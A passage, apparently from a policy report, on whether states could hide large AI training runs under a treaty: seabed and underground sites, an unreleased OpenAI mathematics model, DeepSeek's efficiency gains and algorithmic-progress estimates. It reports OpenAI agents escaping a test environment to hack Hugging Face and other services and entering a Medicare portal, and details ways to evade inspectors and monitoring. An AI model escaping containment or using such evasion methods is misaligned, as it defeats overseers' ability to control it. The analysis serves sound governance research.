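Few shipyards and ships could build an underwater cluster and connect it to power. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which takes much the same skill as building large pressure-proof capsules. Teague and colleagues assume that 20 to 30 shipyards worldwide could make the capsules. About 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can handle the heavy power cables that a cluster would need. Commercial ships broadcast their positions, and radar images can reveal a ship that has switched its transmitter off. Analysts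 already use radar this way to detect illegal fishing and sanctions-breaking.

A seabed cluster would be easiest to detect while its owner was making the capsules and laying the cable. Each repair would expose it again by bringing a ship back to the same place. A cable would not stand out, however, if it was laid before monitoring began or looked like ordinary commercial work. The number of suitable yards could also grow if factories began to produce capsules in series. A controlling state could use its own yards and ships and keep their records secret, but foreign satellites would still photograph them.

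### The likelier places on land

Teague and colleagues conclude that a state is more likely to hide a data centre under ground or in an ordinary industrial building than under water, because technicians could reach the machines and construction would need no fleet of special ships. They consider the industrial building the easiest option, because its deliveries and staff would look normal. They concede that both kinds of land site may be easier to detect than a seabed cluster once they are running. Their calculations cover only the sea, and their ranking of the land sites is a judgement.

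Fordow is better evidence about underground sites. Commercial images showed its entrances, its heap of earth and its building materials, and the 2007 materials were visible even though Iran may have been reusing an older tunnel. A data centre would probably need more digging than Fordow did. If 10,000 H100s fit in 2,000 square metres, as Koopmanschap and Barten estimate, 145,000 would need 29,000 square metres. Halls ten metres high would mean removing about 290,000 cubic metres of rock, before counting space for power and cooling equipment. Observers would almost certainly notice that much digging, unless the cavern already existed.

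Analysts could easily misread tunnelling, as they did at Fordow. Brannan notes that Iran had many tunnels on military bases, and the State Department cable mentions many suspect sites that the United States was watching. Armies dig tunnels for ammunition, command posts and shelters, so an analyst who finds a new one has many possible explanations to consider. The decisive information about Fordow came from inside the Iranian state, and a secret data centre would have many more insiders who could talk.

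The discovery of Fordow does not show how often such searches succeed, because sites that stayed hidden are missing from the record. The IAEA wrote in 2009 that the discovery had lowered its confidence that Iran had no other undeclared plants. Fordow also offers little guidance on finding a data centre in a converted industrial building, where there would be no digging to attract attention.

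## An unreleased OpenAI model: training inside a known data centre

A state that trains its model in a data centre outsiders already know about doesn't need a tunnel or a converted factory, and has to hide only what the chips are doing. A partial test came in 2026, when OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, trained a model that it did not release and used it to solve long-standing problems in mathematics. The case shows what outsiders learned, when, and whether they could have learned it without the company's help. It can't show how long a determined state could keep such a model secret, because OpenAI broke no limit and announced the model itself.

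### What outsiders knew, and who told them

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal system had settled a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, which is whether a smoothly moving fluid can develop a point where its speed grows without limit. The system produced a proof that this can happen, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, and a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI described the model behind the system as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, the flagship it had begun to release five days earlier.

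By OpenAI's account, training began on 28 August and was still under way at the time of the announcement. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of seven that includes this one. They set the new model to work on all the open problems on the list, using large groups of agents, which are copies of the model that can use tools and message one another. One group, running about 10,000 agents at once, found the proof on 5 September, and the Lean check took another 17 hours. The public heard of the model 11 days after its training began and three days after the proof was found.

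Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, heard slightly sooner. They had spent almost a year on related problems, and the rumour turned out to be about them. OpenAI says that it contacted them after it had finished on 6 September. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, relays a different account from Buckmaster, who says the pair heard that OpenAI knew of their work and contacted the company themselves. Scientific American reports that Buckmaster discussed the matter by telephone on Sunday 6 September. In both accounts, a rumour led to the contact and OpenAI told the pair the facts.

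OpenAI may have given an earlier hint of this training. In August it wrote that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning was on hold while it improved safety. In reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) disclosed that a large run of this kind had restarted on 28 August, the day training of the mathematics model began. OpenAI does not say that the two runs are the same. If they are, the model's pretraining must have happened earlier, on a date OpenAI has not given.

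| Date in 2026 | What outsiders learned | How |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run is on hold | From the company |
| 1 September | A large run restarted on 28 August | From the company |
| 6 September | Two mathematicians learn of the Navier–Stokes effort | Rumour, then the company |
| 8 September | The model exists and has produced the proof | From the company |
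| Later in September | It has solved more than 100 open problems | From the company |
| 6 October | 722 manuscripts appear online | From the company |
| Late October | Results in computer science and physics follow | From the company |
| 24 November | Staff describe debates about keeping new models internal | Leaks to the press |

The October release revealed much more about the results than about the model. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that the manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results and come from the same model as the Navier–Stokes proof. OpenAI published estimates of the computation needed for the results but, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, withheld the model's name and the prompts. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes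 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI was working to release the model but gave no date.

OpenAI had apparently still not released the model by early December. It released GPT-6.2 on 17 November, but Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a Brazilian account of an Axios investigation, distinguishes GPT-6.2 from the unreleased systems that worried staff. On 1 December OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was still describing the company's next class of models as yet to come, according to ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026).

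More than two dozen people who knew about the internal debates spoke to Axios, so a company can't count on its staff to stay silent. Their accounts appeared 88 days after training began, which would be before a 100-day run finished. However, the models' existence was no longer a secret, and it takes more courage to reveal a project that nobody outside has heard of.

### Why a busy site does not give away its work

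The announcement of the Navier–Stokes proof doesn't name the data centre where the model was trained. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its largest training run ever, with more than 100,000 chips at a Stargate location. The newer model behind the proof presumably also used one of the large sites that researchers have already mapped.

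Even if the company disclosed its chip count, the size of a training run would also depend on how long it lasted. If the 100,000 chips were Nvidia B200s, each worth about 2.5 H100s, then 100 days at 40% utilisation would give 8.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, well above the estimate for Grok 4. Thirty days would give 2.6 × 10<sup>26</sup>, about half the Grok 4 estimate. A satellite image also can't show who is using the chips. One company may own the building, another may run the servers and a third may rent them from abroad, as ByteDance reportedly did in Malaysia. The building would look the same from above if the tenant changed, or if the existing tenant switched some chips from answering customers' questions to training.

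Power use reveals slightly more, because training and serving users can draw power in different patterns. In pretraining, all the chips calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results, so their power draw rises and falls together every few seconds. Meta reported swings of tens of megawatts when it trained Llama 3. The power draw of a public service instead follows user demand, which is higher during the day than at night. An observer needs a meter on the site's power supply to see either pattern. A satellite that passes once a day or less records the site's heat only at that moment, and the cooling system smooths out changes that last only seconds.

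Operators also make both patterns harder to see for ordinary business reasons. They use batteries or dummy calculations to even out the power swings, which can damage the grid, and they run research jobs on quiet nights so that expensive chips don't sit idle. Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to distinguish, since much of the computation goes into having the model attempt tasks, which is the same kind of work as answering users. The power use of a site training a model this way could look much like that of a site serving users with unusually steady demand.

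OpenAI's summer pause would have been a good chance to try such methods. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported the pause based on the company's own statement. To confirm it, an outside analyst would have needed to know which halls had been training and whether OpenAI had given the idle chips other work. Research and customer products continued throughout, so total power draw may hardly have changed.

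Using a finished model is even harder to detect. In the 88 hours before the Navier–Stokes proof, the agents working on it wrote about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 410,000 a second. If one H100 running a large model writes between 100 and 1,000 tokens a second, the work would have taken between 400 and 4,100 chips, drawing at most about 6 MW. The agents would have needed some additional computing power to read one another's messages, but probably not enough to stand out at a site with 100,000 chips.

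The October results took less computation. OpenAI put the average at about three hours of ChatGPT's most powerful setting, Pro, and it gave the model about 4,000 problems. If every attempt took as much computation as the average result, the whole exercise used the same amount of computation as 4,000 subscribers each running Pro for three hours.

### What an inspector inside could add

The clearest difference between training and serving is that only training changes the model's parameters, and the operator saves new copies of them during the run. An inspector with access to the machines could observe this, but nobody could from outside the building.

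Such an inspector could start with the records of the scheduler, the software that assigns chips to jobs, to see which customer had booked how many chips and since when. The inspector could use the saved copies of the model to see how large it was and how it had developed, and could rerun a short stretch of training between two copies to check that the declared code and data produced the change. An inspector who visited OpenAI's data centre in early September could have confirmed the start date and measured the run, whereas everyone else has had to rely on the company's account.

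An operator could still label a forbidden job as customer service, so the inspector would need to check a sample of jobs chosen without warning. If the site's owner appoints the inspectors, it also decides which jobs they sample, how long they stay and who reads their report. An inspector who found an unexplained booking would be reporting it to the people who made it. A foreign government would receive a certificate that the site had passed, but couldn't tell it from one issued after an honest inspection.

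OpenAI's handling of its mathematics results shows on a small scale how much an appointed body depends on the organisation that appoints it. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the company formed an advisory group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and that the group urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computation behind such results. OpenAI consulted the group and followed part of its advice. The group is independent and its advice was public, but it could not make OpenAI disclose the rest. It was also set up to advise on publication, not to inspect data centres.

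Governments have also depended on companies' goodwill. In August 2026 OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra because the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. A White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

### When a model's actions expose it

A model whose training nobody can see may still leave traces when it acts. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share models and data. The agents had escaped from a controlled test environment, and Fortune reports that they also hacked four other services. The mathematics model wasn't responsible, since its training began more than a month later.

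OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, seven to nine days after the attack. If a similar attack happened at the start of a 100-day training run and took as long to trace, the run would still have about 90 days left.

Notification took much longer in the Australian case. An OpenAI agent entered a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, and the government was not told until September. Without exact dates, the lag could be anywhere from 63 to 121 days. At the upper end, a 100-day training run that began on the day of the intrusion would have finished before the government heard about it.

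Both lags understate the difficulty of catching a state. Hugging Face could see that somebody had attacked it, but OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents. A state in OpenAI's position could have kept quiet, and the victim would have had to consider criminals, other governments and anyone with access to a capable public model. Even a correct accusation would establish only that the state had a model, which it might have trained legally, either before a ban or below the limit.

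A cautious state could also avoid such accidents by testing its model on machines with no internet connection and using it only for work that stays inside the government, such as designing weapons or improving the next model. Outsiders would then have no incident to investigate, and could infer very little from a year without one. But OpenAI's agents escaped from an environment meant to contain them, so a state's precautions might also fail. Mistakes in tests run during training are the most useful to a rival, because they can expose the run while there is still time to respond.

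Results can also give a model away. A state that solved the Navier–Stokes problem would show that it had something remarkable, though not necessarily a secret model. Buckmaster and Alpöge made their own breakthrough, on a simpler set of fluid equations, with extensive help from Claude and OpenAI's Codex, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. Meta says that mathematicians solved five open problems with its Muse Spark model through the ordinary chat window. A startling proof could therefore come from good, patient mathematicians using public tools.

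A state could also publish its AI's results under the names of human scientists. The Romanian news report *OpenAI publică rezultate în matematică, informatică și fizică* describes how OpenAI invited outside experts to explain its October results in computer science in papers of their own, and does not claim academic credit. OpenAI did this openly and posted the AI's own material separately. A government that withheld the AI's material would have a stream of impressive papers by its own scientists. Foreign experts might find the pace suspicious, but they would have trouble proving anything from it.

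### Should a laboratory keep its progress secret?

Some of the arguments for secrecy justify restricting access to a model, but not hiding its existence from a government or the public. Exame reports that people who spoke to Axios said the newest models at OpenAI and Anthropic had become harder to control in internal tests, and that some might never be released to the public. GPT-6 Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems, so OpenAI limited access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

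The better argument for hiding a model's existence is that news of a breakthrough makes competitors hurry. The Navier–Stokes episode is direct evidence of this. OpenAI began its effort partly because of the rumour about a rival, and within days had thousands of agents working on the problem. If a company or state announced a powerful model, others could likewise cut corners to catch up, and thieves would learn where to look.

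The same episode also counts against secrecy, because the rumour was wrong. OpenAI believed that Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved Navier–Stokes, when they had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. A prompt announcement would have given OpenAI less to chase. Secrecy also didn't work well, since the pair's breakthrough came on 15 August and the rumour had reached OpenAI by 1 September. Two governments in this position might each have prepared for a model that the other didn't have.

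A laboratory may also want time to check its claims. When OpenAI said in September that its model had solved more than 100 problems but did not say which, some mathematicians complained that they could not verify anything. That is a reason for a short delay while experts read the proofs, but not for leaving out the model's name or the computation it used, which the company knows from the start.

The most practical objection to secrecy is that a model can do harm without being released. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested at the time. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system inside a company does not remove its risks. Outsiders who don't know that a model exists cannot prepare for its mistakes.

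Secrecy also affects who benefits. *Getting Access*, a post on the website of Columbia University's mathematics department, complains that a small group of physicists is withholding proofs that OpenAI gave them. It also describes "academics only" sessions at a workshop, where participants feared that the laboratories would take their ideas and exploit them with better models. The claims are partly hearsay, but the worry is reasonable. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on the drafts he and Alpöge had put into Codex. OpenAI says nobody looked up their data, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use helped improve its models. A state that controlled the supply of AI chips and also ran popular AI services could study other people's research while hiding its own.

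Secrecy matters more if models start to speed up AI research, because each secret model then helps to build the next and the gap between insiders and everyone else widens. OpenAI has said that it and other companies should be required to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves its own successors. It adds that disclosure has to be balanced against protecting security and proprietary information, which leaves much discretion over what to disclose.

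The case for a laboratory telling at least one outside authority early seems much stronger than the case for telling nobody, and it can do so without publishing anything that helps its rivals. A controlling state has no authority above it to tell. It also has less reason to disclose a breakthrough than a company does. A company gains customers, investors and recruits from the announcement, while a state that had broken a training limit would be revealing its own violation. Its staff could still leak, as people in earlier secret state programmes did, but they would risk prison as well as their jobs.

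## DeepSeek-V3: how efficiency gains shrink what must be hidden

If better training methods reduce the computation a state needs, it has fewer chips to hide and fewer people to keep quiet. DeepSeek-V3, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, shows how small a training run can be. In DeepSeek's own tests, it performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading American models at the time. DeepSeek did not try to conceal the run, but it was so small that a satellite search might well have missed the building where it took place.

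### A run on 2,048 chips

According to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, or about 57 days. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that Meta used about eight times as many chips for its largest Llama 3 model. At 1 to 1.5 kilowatts per chip, DeepSeek's cluster would have drawn 2 to 3 MW, well under the 10 MW detection floor.

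A common rule is that a training run takes about six FLOP per parameter per token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Using the 37 billion figure, the rule gives about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, less than a hundredth of the estimate for Grok 4 but more than three times the limit in the draft US–China treaty.

DeepSeek put the cost of the run at $5.576 million, assuming that a chip rents for $2 an hour. That figure excludes earlier research and trial runs comparing designs, algorithms and data, as well as the training of a model from the DeepSeek-R1 series, whose reasoning V3 learned to imitate. A secret project could hardly rent its chips from a cloud company, and buying 2,048 H100s at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each would cost about $64 million.

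Outsiders disagree about how many chips DeepSeek had besides the 2,048 used for V3's final training run. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, said he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s. SemiAnalysis estimated a similar total but thought it included H800s and the weaker H20. If they were roughly right, the final run used about 4% of the company's chips. DeepSeek has acknowledged using Nvidia chips without saying whether export bans covered them, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*. A state secretly copying V3 would need more than 2,048 chips if it also had to develop the methods, but the dispute leaves it unclear how many more.

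### Where the savings came from

The largest saving comes from using only a small fraction of the parameters at a time. Parts of the model consist of many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Using all 671 billion parameters on the same text would take 18 times as much arithmetic. A model that did so might also perform better, so the true efficiency gain may be smaller than 18-fold.

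Routers tend to overload a few experts and leave the others idle, which wastes computing power. Developers usually add a penalty to the training objective to prevent this, but too large a penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a handicap that rises after a training step in which the expert had too much work and falls after one in which it had too little.

The engineers also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which saved time and memory. They had the chips exchange results while calculating, which avoided most of the delay from the H800's slow connections. They never had to return to an earlier saved copy during the run. A state with only inferior chips could use the same methods, since DeepSeek published them along with the model.

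### DeepSeek's models of 2026

DeepSeek launched a preview of its next generation, V4, in April 2026. *Towards Highly Efficient Million-Token Context Intelligence* (2026) describes two versions, V4-Pro, which uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters at a time, and V4-Flash, which uses 13 billion of 284 billion. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* reports that Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens of text and Flash on 32 trillion.

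By the same rule, pretraining took about 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for V4-Pro and 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> for V4-Flash. At 40% of peak speed, 2,800 H100s could pretrain V4-Pro in 100 days on 3 to 4 MW. Post-training would add to this, and in some recent models it is a large share of total training compute.

V4-Pro came out nine months after Grok 4 and was trained with an estimated fiftieth of the computation. DeepSeek says that it trails only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on tests of world knowledge. This is the company's own claim about one kind of test, but if V4-Pro is as capable as Grok 4 overall, a state could already match the capability of the largest known training run using a cluster that would be hard to find by satellite.

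China may also be able to do this with its own chips sooner than DeepSeek's earlier failure on Huawei's Ascends suggested. Huawei says its chips did some of V4's training. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) relays a claim by the Shenzhen government that 1,000 Ascend 910Cs post-trained the full model. DeepSeek plans to use the Ascend 950 as the main training chip for its next model, V5, in 2027, according to *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026). *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) attributes the partnership partly to DeepSeek's inability to buy all the computing power it needs.

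A published model can reveal which chips made it. Before training starts, software fills a model with random values, and traces of these survive in the finished parameters. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* reports a search for the hardware and settings that reproduce those traces. Six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, whose export to China the United States restricts. The match is evidence, but not proof, that the companies also trained the models on Blackwells. Nobody could run this test on a model that a state kept secret unless somebody leaked or stole a copy.

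### What the estimates of efficiency measure

DeepSeek's models are single cases. Researchers measure the general trend by tracking how much less computation it takes over time to reach a fixed level of performance. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that matching AlexNet, a famous image-recognition program from 2012, took 44 times less computation by 2019, a halving every 16 months.

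Language models have improved faster. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) studied more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 of how well models predicted the next word in standard collections of text. The computation needed to reach a given accuracy halved about every eight months, which is about a threefold fall each year. This figure covers only pretraining, so it excludes the later gains from teaching models to reason step by step.

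Other estimates are surprisingly close to it, given their methods. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and a figure of about threefold from a study of the falling price of running models.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used broader measures of ability. It combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one score per model. It then estimated how much more computation alone raises a model's score, and credited any further rise among leading models to better methods. The result was a sixfold gain in efficiency a year, with a range from no gain to fiftyfold. The range is wide because only 12 models, from three generations of Meta's Llama, could be used to estimate the effect of computation alone. Using only the second generation gives a fourfold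 gain, and using only the third gives a twentyfold gain.

The highest figures come from Aaron Scher of MIRI, lead author of the draft treaty. In *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (December 2025), he asks how quickly others can match an existing model. For each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks, he drew a line through the models that reached it with less computation than any before them. The computation required falls 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold a year in an average weighted by his own judgement.

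These trend lines are based on few models, and some give absurd results. At one capability level, the required computation appears to fall 30,000-fold a year, partly because Grok 3 reached that level first and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with, by most estimates, far less computation. A commenter argued that results this spread out made the method unreliable, though he agreed that threefold was too low for developers who are catching up. Scher expects about 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the figure is between 2 and 200.

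Catching up is faster than advancing, partly because a developer can train a model on the output of a better one (distillation) and partly because it already knows the goal is reachable. Some of the measured efficiency gain may come from developers tuning their models to the benchmarks, and some from newer models doing more computation when they answer, which estimates of training computation leave out.

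The right estimate for a secret project depends on its aim. A state that wanted to match a model already in use could distil it and might achieve rates like Scher's. A state that wanted to surpass every existing model would have no better model to distil, so the lower estimates are more relevant. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews most of these studies and settles on a tenfold efficiency gain a year, with a likely range from 2 to 50, but describes this as a guess that might change from day to day.

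### When the example run reaches the detection floor

The example run needs 145,000 H100s for 100 days. To find how long it takes for the requirement to fall to a smaller number of chips, divide the logarithm of the reduction by the logarithm of the yearly gain:

years = log(145,000 ÷ smaller number of chips) ÷ log(yearly gain)

| Yearly gain | Years until 10,000 H100s are enough (10–15 MW) | Years until 1,000 are enough (1–1.5 MW) | Years until 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is enough |
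|---|---|---|---|
| 3× (pretraining only) | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| 6× (benchmark scores) | 1.5 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| 10× (Epoch AI's best guess) | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| 16× (catching up, median) | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 60× (catching up, weighted average) | 0.65 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so the first column may already be in the past. If efficiency improves threefold a year, 10,000 H100s would be enough to match it from about the end of 2027. At sixfold a year, they would be enough from around the start of 2027, and at the catch-up rates they became enough in the first half of 2026.

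Grok 4 may also be a poor starting point, because it used an unusually large amount of computation for its ability. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 performed about as well a month later with roughly a fifth of the computation. With GPT-5 as the starting point, the example would begin at 29,000 H100s, and even a threefold yearly efficiency gain would bring it to the floor in one year.

The last column shows when a run within the draft treaty's limit could match Grok 4. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, this would take three and a half years, after which nobody would need to hide such a run. This is partly why the drafters want to restrict research as well as chips. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that governments would have to keep lowering any such limit, and that training methods that need little communication between chips would make it harder to enforce. Scher and Thiergart likewise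 expect that inspectors would have to monitor a growing share of the world's computing power.

Efficiency gains also help a state hide training at a declared site. The example run would take about 4% of the yearly chip-hours at a site with a million H100s, but a run on 10,000 chips for 100 days would take only 0.3%. A visiting inspector who relied on adding up chip-hours could hardly find a gap that small. Koopmanschap and Barten expect inspections to keep working as compute requirements fall because inspectors would monitor each chip individually, which may be true of inspections that use cameras or logs kept inside the chips.

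### If the dangerous level is higher

The table's entries are for Grok 4's level of ability, but rivals will have better models, and the abilities that governments fear most may need far more computation than any run so far. Each tenfold increase in the computation needed at the start adds 2.1 years to every entry if efficiency improves threefold a year, 1.3 years if sixfold and one year if tenfold.

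If the largest training runs kept growing about fivefold a year, the secret project would never catch up through efficiency gains. Even to stay two years behind the leaders, it would need a bigger cluster every year, however good its methods became. But if governments let the leaders keep growing, the state would have no limit to break. If they imposed a halt, matching the last public model would take less compute each year.

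The remaining case is that only models well beyond today's are dangerous. Distillation would not help then, because it brings a smaller model closer to its teacher but not beyond it. At the lower rates of efficiency gain, the hardware needed for a project with 25 times Grok 4's computation would fall to 10,000 H100s after 3.3 years if efficiency improved sixfold a year, or 5.4 years if it improved threefold. Until then, the project would need a site large enough for observers to find.

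### If a ban slows research

The yearly gains come from thousands of researchers who work openly or move between companies. A halt that restricted their work would slow the gains. If progress fell to about a third of its present speed, as MIRI's researcher guessed, all the times in the table would triple. In the sixfold-a-year case, the example run would then reach the floor after four and a half years instead of one and a half.

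However, a ban would not take back what researchers have already published. DeepSeek's report on V3 explains its methods in enough detail for a competent team to copy many of them, and the company has also published the model. A project could greatly reduce the computation it needs by applying known techniques that the builders of the largest models had not yet used. The drop in computation from Grok 4 to GPT-5 had already happened by August 2025, so it did not depend on research done after the ban.

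AI systems may also do more of the research. Scher and Thiergart point out that finding better algorithms is mostly intellectual work, which developers may automate early. The draft treaty would let people keep running existing models, so a state could use them to improve its training methods without breaking any limit on training. People disagree about how much this would speed up the research, because new ideas still need testing.

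### If the gains need large experiments

The best argument that hidden projects would progress slowly is that large advances need large-scale tests. Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain GPT-4.5, described many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", according to Epoch AI. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, researchers at the University of Chicago reviewed past advances and found that the biggest had needed a lot of computation to develop and confirm.

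The study behind MIRI's doubts about chip controls found that about two-thirds of the innovations it covered needed less computing power than 16 H100s supply. About two-thirds also used less than 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP for their experiments, so limits on chips would stop only about a third of them.

Both findings can be true, because a count of innovations treats a minor adjustment and a new architecture as equal. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to one change, replacing older networks called LSTMs with the transformer. Better balancing model size against the amount of training text accounts for most of the rest. The cheap two-thirds of innovations may therefore have produced only a small part of the total gain. Such progress comes in jumps, and a hidden project might wait years for one or make it in the first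 month, so the dates in the table are averages at best.

The same study suggests that small runs benefit less. In its experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the size of the run, from about 6-fold at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. If other innovations behave similarly, a state that shrinks its run will gain less from them than it expected. The evidence for this effect is limited, since the experiments stopped at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, far below any commercial run. Ho and his colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind had too little data to test for it and assumed that the gain is the same at every size. DeepSeek's V3 and V4 are good evidence that runs of 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP can still use modern methods well.

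The need for tests would delay a small hidden project more than a large one. At 40% of peak speed, 10,000 H100s can run an experiment of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in 42 minutes and one of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in three days. A site of that size, near the detection floor, could therefore test its own ideas at a serious scale before the main run. With 1,000 chips, the larger experiment would take a month, and a project with a few hundred chips would have to guess whether its ideas work at that scale.

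DeepSeek shows how a developer can run fewer tests. It had already proved V3's main design in a predecessor, V2. But no one had shown that training with 8-bit numbers would work on a model this large until DeepSeek trained V3. A secret project could take the same risk, though a failure would set it back by months.

### What a controlling state could keep to itself

An ordinary developer's efficiency gains soon leak to competitors through papers, published models and staff who change jobs. A state that controlled the chip supply could forbid its researchers to publish or leave. If it made its methods three times as efficient each year while everyone else's stayed the same, after three years its 10,000 chips would do work for which others would need 270,000. A foreign analyst who found the site and assumed it used published methods would conclude that it could do only 7% of a Grok 4 run in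 100 days.

The state's role as inspector would add to this lead. If one state alone ran the draft treaty's checks on training code, it would see every developer's best ideas. It could also refuse to approve a promising technique and then use it in its own project.

Outsiders could not measure the state's lead in efficiency, because all the estimates of efficiency rely on models whose performance they can test and whose computation they can estimate. A secret laboratory adds nothing to this data, so the published trend might flatten during a halt while the state's own methods kept improving. To be safe, observers would have to assume that those methods had improved at about the old rate and look for smaller sites every year.

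The lead may be smaller than this. A secret laboratory loses the criticism and competition of its peers, and it has to choose staff for loyalty as well as talent. DeepSeek built V3 on a great deal of other people's published work, including the transformer itself, and under a halt the state would no longer have a supply of new work to build on. Epoch AI also suspects that part of the measured progress came from using a few good ideas in ever larger runs, which a project limited to 10,000 chips could not do. A threefold yearly gain may therefore be optimistic for one government's secret team, unless AI systems do much of its research.

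The controlling state would probably still gain more than anyone else, mainly because the inspections hold its competitors back. Even if its researchers improved efficiency only 1.5-fold a year, they would be 3.4 times as efficient as the rest of the world after three years. The example run would then need about 43,000 H100s, still well above the detection floor.

### More computing per megawatt

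Satellites detect power and cooling equipment, so chips that do more work per watt also make training easier to hide. Epoch AI estimates that the third building at Google's Omaha site, which opened about two years after the first, has 2.8 times the computing power on the same electricity, a gain of about 1.6-fold a year. The comparison covers only one company's chips, and it uses their speed with 8-bit numbers, so the gain may be smaller for training that needs more precision. Scher and Thiergart cite a gain of 1.3-fold a year, but that is in computing power per dollar.

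Gains from algorithms and chips multiply. If algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.6-fold, the power needed for the example run falls 4.8-fold a year and reaches 10 MW after 1.7 years, compared with 2.4 years from algorithmic gains alone. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, it takes 1.2 years instead of 1.5.

Only a state with access to new chips gets the second gain. A government that hid H100s before a halt would still have H100s years later. A state that controls the chip supply could replace its hidden chips with each new generation, if its designers were still allowed to develop better ones. But each replacement would bring trucks and installers back to the site, and more people would learn where it was.

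## The Manhattan Project and Biopreparat: how secret state programmes were found

Efficiency gains may make a covert training run small enough for satellites to miss, but people still have to build, operate and hide it. Two secret programmes of the last century show how such people can expose a state, and how long that can take. The United States, with British and Canadian help, built the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project between 1942 and 1945. Biopreparat was a network of Soviet institutes that developed biological weapons from the 1970s, in violation of a treaty the Soviet Union had helped to draft. Both cases resemble that of a state that controls the supply of AI chips. The Americans and British tried to corner the world's uranium, and Moscow was one of three capitals that kept the treaty's official records.

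### Buying up the uranium

In June 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill created the Combined Development Trust, a joint agency that bought uranium and thorium ore abroad. Its chairman was General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project. The Trust mainly wanted ore from the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo, by far the richest then known. In December 1945 Groves reported that the Trust and its partners controlled about 97% of uranium output in the countries known to be producing it.

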